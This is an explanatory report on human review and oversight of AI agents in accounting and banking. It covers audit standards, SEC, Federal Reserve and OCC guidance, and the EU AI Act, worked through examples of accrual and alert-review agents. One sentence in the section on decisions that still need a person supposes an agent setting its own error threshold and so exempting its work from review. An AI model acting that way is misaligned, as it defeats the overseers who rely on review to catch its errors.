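Reviewing all 360 small accruals beforehand would take 36 hours at six minutes each. If 5 percent are wrong, the company would have 18 errors to correct afterwards, which might take six hours at 20 minutes each. Correcting errors afterwards is the better choice only if the later checks find them and any that remain are too small to matter in the published accounts. If the agent could also pay suppliers based on these entries, the payments would need their own check.

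### Decisions that still need a person

A program can check whether an entry balances or a delivery has an accrual, and a person adds little by checking again. Schindler (2026), in *The most useful question about AI in audit*, argues that an audit stays defensible when it is clear which answers to hand back to a human. For company accounts, these include answers where the evidence conflicts, the policy allows more than one treatment, or a mistake would be hard to undo. An interviewee in AB magazine's *Audit's not-so-secret agents* likewise leaves auditors to decide whether information from AI is accurate, relevant and appropriate.

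Although GPT-4o caught more errors than people did in one experiment, a human reviewer is still useful. The accountant can obtain evidence that neither model has, for example by phoning the foreman about the castings, and she has the authority to overrule the preparer. A person should also decide how many errors the company will tolerate and approve any change to the threshold, since an agent that sets its own threshold could exempt its work from review.

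The approval screen should give the reviewer more choices than approve and reject. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* proposes a framework that lets a reviewer confirm, correct, abstain or escalate. If she can't tell whether an engineer agreed to pay a consultant $12,000 or only asked for a quote, she can abstain until the engineer calls her back.

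## What regulators and auditors expect of the review

If the accountant holds the consultant's $12,000 entry until the engineer calls back, she can note what she asked and what he told her. An external auditor can later use that note as evidence that she reviewed the entry, and it is much stronger evidence than her signature. In a 2013 alert about audits of internal control, the PCAOB's staff told auditors that a sign-off by itself provides little or no evidence that a review works.

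### Testing the design

The PCAOB's *AS 2201 ARM Amendment* requires the auditor to test both the design and the operation of a control, and to say so in the audit report. The amendments to AS 2201 take effect on 15 December 2026 but do not change its paragraphs on testing controls.

The auditor tests the design by assuming that the accountant follows the procedure exactly, then working out whether a material error could still get through. Suppose an error of $500,000 would be material for the manufacturer, and the 360 small accruals total $1.5 million. Scattered mistakes are unlikely to reach $500,000, because they would have to misstate a third of the money in the same direction. But if a fault made the agent post each small accrual twice, the company would overstate its costs by $1.5 million. The accountant wouldn't catch this, because she never sees those entries.

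The controller's month-end comparison of actual and expected costs might catch the duplicates. They would stand out if the controller looks into any difference above $100,000, but would pass if the controller ignores differences below $2 million. The auditor therefore has to find out whether somebody makes the comparison and how large a difference triggers an investigation.

Missing accruals can cause larger misstatements than inflated ones. Under AS 2201, an overstatement generally can't exceed the account's recorded amount, but an understatement can.

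The auditor also has to test the list that the accountant works from, which software produces by selecting entries of $10,000 or more. An auditor could independently apply the $10,000 limit to every entry in the ledger and compare the result with the accountant's list. The two lists would still match after the analyst's prompt edit, because the software applies the limit correctly to entries that are now smaller. To find the split orders, the auditor would have to add up the entries for each purchase order.

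A company can't defend a weak design by showing that no error has got through. Under AS 2201, the severity of a weakness depends on how likely the controls are to miss a misstatement and how large the misstatement could be, not on whether one has occurred.

### Testing the operation

The auditor then checks whether the accountant followed the procedure and was able to do it well. Asking her is not enough by itself. Other evidence varies in how much it supports:

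| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and date | Somebody approved the list | Whether she opened any orders |
| Log of opened documents | She had the order on her screen | Whether she compared the amounts |
| Corrections, with her reasons | She caught some errors | How many she missed |
| The auditor's re-performance of a sample | Whether her decisions on those entries were right | Entries that never reached her |
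| Results from planted errors | Roughly what share of errors she catches | Whether real errors are harder to spot |

In the steel castings case, the auditor's conclusion depends on what he re-performs. If he repeats the accountant's procedure, he opens the purchase order, finds 80 castings at $310, agrees with her $24,800 and passes the review. If he starts from the delivery note instead, he sees the foreman's "10 cracked" in the margin and finds that the accrual is $3,100 too high. The accountant followed the procedure, so the fault is in the procedure's design.

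The valves are different because the order showed $13,000 and the reviewer approved $31,000. An auditor who picks that entry has found a failure in the control's operation. One failure doesn't necessarily make the control ineffective, because AS 2201 allows for some deviations. The auditor would want to know why it happened and would probably test more entries.

How much evidence the auditor needs about a control depends on the risk. AS 2201 lists factors that affect this risk, such as how much judgement the control requires, changes in transaction volume, and how far the control depends on others. The accountant's review depends heavily on the controls over who can edit the prompt. If anyone in the cost department can change it without approval, an auditor has good reason to ask for more evidence about the review.

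### When the agent changes during the year

The auditor's opinion on internal control applies to one date, usually the last day of the financial year. For a monthly review, auditors commonly test only a few of the year's 12 runs. Suppose the manufacturer's auditor tests March and June and finds no problems, and the analyst edits the prompt in September. The tests were sound, but they provide little evidence about the review at year-end, because the entries now arrive in a different form.

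If the company notices in October and applies the $10,000 limit to whole purchase orders, the auditor can test the new procedure in the following months. AS 2201 lets auditors skip testing a replaced control if the new one has run long enough to test. A company that fixes its procedure in the last week of December may leave the auditor too little to test. For the audit of the accounts, the auditor may also need to examine the September accruals directly.

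AS 2201 allows a shortcut called benchmarking for fully automated controls. The auditor tests the control once to set a baseline, and in later years can mainly check that nobody has changed it, provided the company's controls over program changes, access and computer operations also work. To check that ordinary software hasn't changed, the auditor might rely on a report of when each program was last compiled.

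A configuration fingerprint could serve a similar purpose for an AI agent, but the benchmarking shortcut doesn't fully carry over. AS 2201 describes benchmarking as especially useful for purchased software that the company is unlikely to change. With a purchased AI agent, the vendor or the model's provider may make changes, and some of these don't alter the fingerprint. The agent can also give different answers when nothing has changed. A matching fingerprint is good evidence that nobody edited the prompt, but the auditor still needs recent results to know whether the accruals are right.

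Auditors of US private companies follow standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) instead. In October 2025, the AICPA published questions and answers about technology in audits. This guidance directs auditors to understand a company's IT environment, the risks it creates and the general IT controls that address them, according to Ho of the news service Checkpoint News. For an AI agent, those controls would include controls over changes to its prompts and tools.

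Audit firms face the same questions about their own use of AI. The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, published its first guidance on AI in audits in June 2025. In an accompanying review, it found that the six largest firms did not formally monitor how their automated tools affected audit quality. Without such monitoring, a firm could report how many audits used a tool but not whether the tool helped find misstatements. Similarly, a company that tracks only approval rates cannot tell whether its reviewers are catching errors.

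### The SEC chief accountant's statement

On 3 December 2026, Kurt Hohl, the SEC's chief accountant, published *Responsible Use of Super Intelligence in Financial Reporting*. The SEC posted it among its speeches and statements, according to Newsroom America's *SEC Chief Accountant Kurt Hohl Addresses Responsible Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), so it is not a new rule. It still matters to companies because the chief accountant is the SEC's main adviser on accounting and auditing.

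"Super Intelligence", or SI, is the US government's new name for AI. The term comes from Executive Order 14434. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, applies it to everything that US law previously called artificial intelligence. An invoice reader or an accruals agent therefore counts as SI, even though researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people. President Trump has said that the SEC plans to make the term mandatory (Bramwell, 2026, *Trump Says SEC Plans to Mandate Use of 'Super Intelligence' Term*).

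Hohl wants companies to review AI output more closely until they have enough evidence that the system is reliable. They can then gradually stop checking every output as it appears, but they can't stop overseeing the system. Management remains responsible for the system's design, deployment, output and monitoring, and can't pass that responsibility to a technology supplier. According to a Chinese news report, 观点新媒体's *美国SEC警示财报AI风险 管理层责任不得转移技术供应商* (2026), Hohl regards excessive reliance on AI as a failure of human accountability.

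The manufacturer could follow this approach by checking all 400 accruals for the first few months, then only the 40 largest plus a random sample. If the agent's vendor later switched models, Hohl's argument would support returning to closer review until the company had tested the new model. The argument also means that the manufacturer can't excuse a bad accrual by blaming the vendor's change.

His position is compatible with COSO's, which allows management to rely on AI output if it has enough evidence. Both leave management to decide how much evidence is enough.

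### The gap in US bank guidance

For 15 years, US banks managed the risks of their models under guidance known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance covers traditional statistical models and AI, except for generative and agentic AI, which it excludes because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It also excludes simple arithmetic and software that only follows fixed rules.

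An anti-money-laundering analyst could therefore handle one alert with three systems, only one of which the guidance covers. A fixed rule flags a payment, but the guidance doesn't count the rule as a model. A statistical model ranks the alert, and the guidance applies to it. A language model drafts a reason for closing the alert, and the guidance doesn't apply to it, although the draft is what the analyst reads before she decides.

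For the models it covers, SR 26-2 calls for "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people with enough expertise, independence and influence to get a model changed. They challenge the model as a whole rather than each output, but the idea would still be useful for a review step. The manufacturer's accountant knows her suppliers and doesn't report to the analyst who wrote the prompt, but she may lack the influence to get the prompt changed.

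SR 26-2 is guidance, so supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if a bank manages its models so badly that it breaks the law or becomes unsafe. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They expect a bank's own risk management to determine suitable controls, even for generative AI.

An opinion article in American Banker agrees that the old framework suited language models poorly but objects that the agencies removed it without a replacement. It predicts that examiners will still ask banks how they test and monitor generative AI, so banks have to prepare answers without knowing the standard. In May, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said that banks were relying on existing risk frameworks and that regulators should assess whether their guidance was fit for the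 future (Quartz, 2026). The agencies had also announced plans in April to request information on banks' use of AI (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026).

### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), published on 4 November 2026, is a framework to help the agency's examiners evaluate banks' use of AI. It applies mainly to generative and agentic AI, so it covers much of what SR 26-2 leaves out. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against the framework, and it contains no enforceable standards. Banks can still use it to see what an examiner may ask.

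The framework has sixteen components, including testing, vendor risk, and documentation and auditability. It also distinguishes two kinds of human oversight, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). A human in the loop reviews and approves an output before the bank uses it, while a human on the loop actively monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene.

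A loan officer who approves each AI recommendation is "in the loop". A supervisor who watches an agent close alerts, and has the practical ability to stop it, is "on the loop". A stop button doesn't always provide that ability. If an agent sends a payment two seconds after choosing the supplier, a supervisor will probably be too late to stop that payment, though she can still prevent the next one. If she is also watching 30 other agents, she may not be able to do even that.

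How closely people need to be involved can depend on the possible harm, whether the bank can reverse the action, the volume of work and how independently the system acts. The framework includes an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers by the consequences of failure and the authority the bank hands over, rather than by how advanced the technology is. The OCC says, for example, that a simple, rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

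By this logic, the same language model could need different reviews in two departments of one bank. If the model drafts a reason for closing an alert and an analyst decides whether to close it, a mistake does harm only if the analyst accepts it. If the model closes the alert itself, the transaction may never be reviewed again. The second arrangement calls for stronger controls even though the model and its error rate are the same.

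Testing also depends on how much is at stake. Morrison Foerster's summary describes monitoring that covers both average performance and rare events that could do serious harm. An agent that closes 99.9 percent of a bank's alerts correctly has a good average, but the remaining 0.1 percent might include an alert about an account used to launder money for years.

The summary gives less guidance on what counts as good evidence of human review. The framework calls for evidence that controls remain effective, and an examiner could reasonably ask for the same things as an auditor: the run record, the analyst's corrections and the result of reopening some closed alerts.

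The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework and states that a human reviewed, edited and approved the text. Like the manufacturer's signature, this statement establishes who takes responsibility but not how carefully anyone checked.

### Whether a person should approve every item

Some banks and regulators doubt that a human in the loop can keep up with AI agents. Shaping Tomorrow's *After Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) reports that participants at the Bank of England's roundtables with regulated firms thought agentic AI challenged the idea of keeping a human in the loop. They also thought traditional model validation was unsustainable as agents multiply, and wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes. The firms have an interest in this view because they would have to pay for the reviewers, but the practical problem is real.

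The International Organization of Securities Commissions, whose members regulate securities markets, noted in May 2026 that some members were experimenting with AI that oversees other AI, and reported growing concern about control and accountability. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries, has consulted on sound practices for adopting AI. Its consultation report discusses the limits of human oversight at scale, according to Certavixx Technologies' *Response to Consultation*.

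A bank with 100,000 money-laundering alerts a month would need almost 16,700 hours to review them all at ten minutes each, or about 119 analysts working 140 hours a month. If an agent closed the alerts and analysts checked a random 5 percent, the bank would need six analysts. It could spend some of the savings on testing the agent, and the six analysts might work more carefully than 119 who approve routine closures all day.

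But if the agent wrongly closes 100 alerts, the sample will contain about five of them, and the other 95 will stay closed. If analysts checked every alert and caught errors at the 41 percent rate of the managers in the budget and job description experiment, they would find 41. That is a poor result for 20 times the labour, but each of the extra 36 might be a real case of money laundering. The five in the sample are more useful if they have something in common. If four involve payments through the same type of company, the bank can reopen every alert of that type.

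The UK's Senior Managers Regime already makes a named senior manager answerable to regulators for each important part of a bank's business, whether a person or a program made a particular decision. This makes it harder for executives to blame a junior analyst who had three minutes to check an alert. But executives can't fix an error that nobody finds, so a bank that drops individual reviews needs another way to find errors.

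The case for keeping reviewers is strongest for payments the bank can't recover, and for closed alerts and rejected loans, where later outcomes seldom reveal a mistake. For the manufacturer's small accruals, good sampling is probably more useful than 360 hurried approvals.

People affected by a decision may also want someone who can hear their side. A rejected loan applicant might know that the income on her file belongs to her brother. A loan officer with the authority to reopen the file can help her in a way that monitoring the lender's average accuracy can't.

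### The EU's duty of human oversight

The EU's AI Act treats AI that assesses individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk. It requires human oversight for such systems, along with risk management, documentation and monitoring after release, as IBM notes in a comparison with SR 26-2. The high-risk category doesn't cover accounting entries or loans to companies, and the Act makes an exception for fraud detection.

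The Act requires a company that supplies a credit-scoring system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. A bank that uses the system has to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Those people need to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly and be able to disregard or reverse it. The design also has to help them remain aware of automation bias. A bank that gives a loan officer 40 files an hour and a single approve button would struggle to show that it meets these conditions.

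The oversight duty was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed its duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). For credit scoring, the new date is 2 December 2027.

EU data protection law already restricts decisions made only by automated means. In a December 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The restrictions may therefore still apply when a loan officer makes the final decision but almost always follows the score.

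### Which rules require a new look after a change

Several of these rules cover changes in general terms, though none was written specifically for an analyst who edits a prompt. Under AS 2201, a change in a control or its process is a reason for the auditor to gather more evidence, but this protects against an outdated review only at the next audit. SEC rules separately require management to evaluate, each reporting period, any change that has materially affected the company's internal control over financial reporting or is reasonably likely to.

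SR 26-2 links the timing and frequency of validation to how often and how much a model changes. When a bank extends a model to a new use, sound practice includes reviewing the existing controls. That would suit an AI review step, but the guidance doesn't cover the language models most likely to need it. Under the OCC's framework, a bank may reassess a use after a material change and may document when its system needs human review. Morrison Foerster's summary is more specific about privacy, which a bank may revisit when the model, provider, data or purpose changes.

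The AI Act has the clearest trigger for reassessing a system. After a "substantial modification", a high-risk system must be reassessed against the Act's requirements, including human oversight. A modification is substantial if the supplier did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose. A bank that makes such a change to a purchased system can take on the supplier's duties.

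| Text | Does a change call for a reassessment? | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| PCAOB, AS 2201 | The auditor takes it into account at the next audit | Binding on auditors |
| SEC rules for management | Yes, if the effect on internal control is material | Binding on public companies |
| Hohl's statement | By implication, because review depends on proven reliability | No new rule |
| Federal Reserve, SR 26-2 | It affects when to validate, but generative AI is out of scope | Guidance |
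| OCC, examiner framework | A bank may reassess after a material change | None for banks |
| COSO's AI guidance | Yes, before a significant change takes effect | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act | Yes, after a substantial modification | Binding from 2 December 2027 |

Most of these tests depend on somebody judging how important a change is. The analyst who switched the agent to one entry per order line would probably have called the change minor, and so would an IT manager who saw only that total accruals stayed the same. Under the SEC's rules, management had to evaluate the change if it was reasonably likely to have a material effect on internal control, but nobody in management knew about it.

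Under the AI Act, it would be harder to decide whether the same edit to a credit-scoring system is a substantial modification. Suppose a German bank has a loan officer review every applicant whose score falls within ten points of the cut-off, and a new prompt spreads the scores out so that half of those applicants no longer qualify for review. The bank still scores the same people for the same purpose, but it has weakened the human oversight that the original assessment was based on. That seems a good reason to treat the edit as substantial, unless the supplier planned the edit and assessed its effect on the loan officer's queue in advance.
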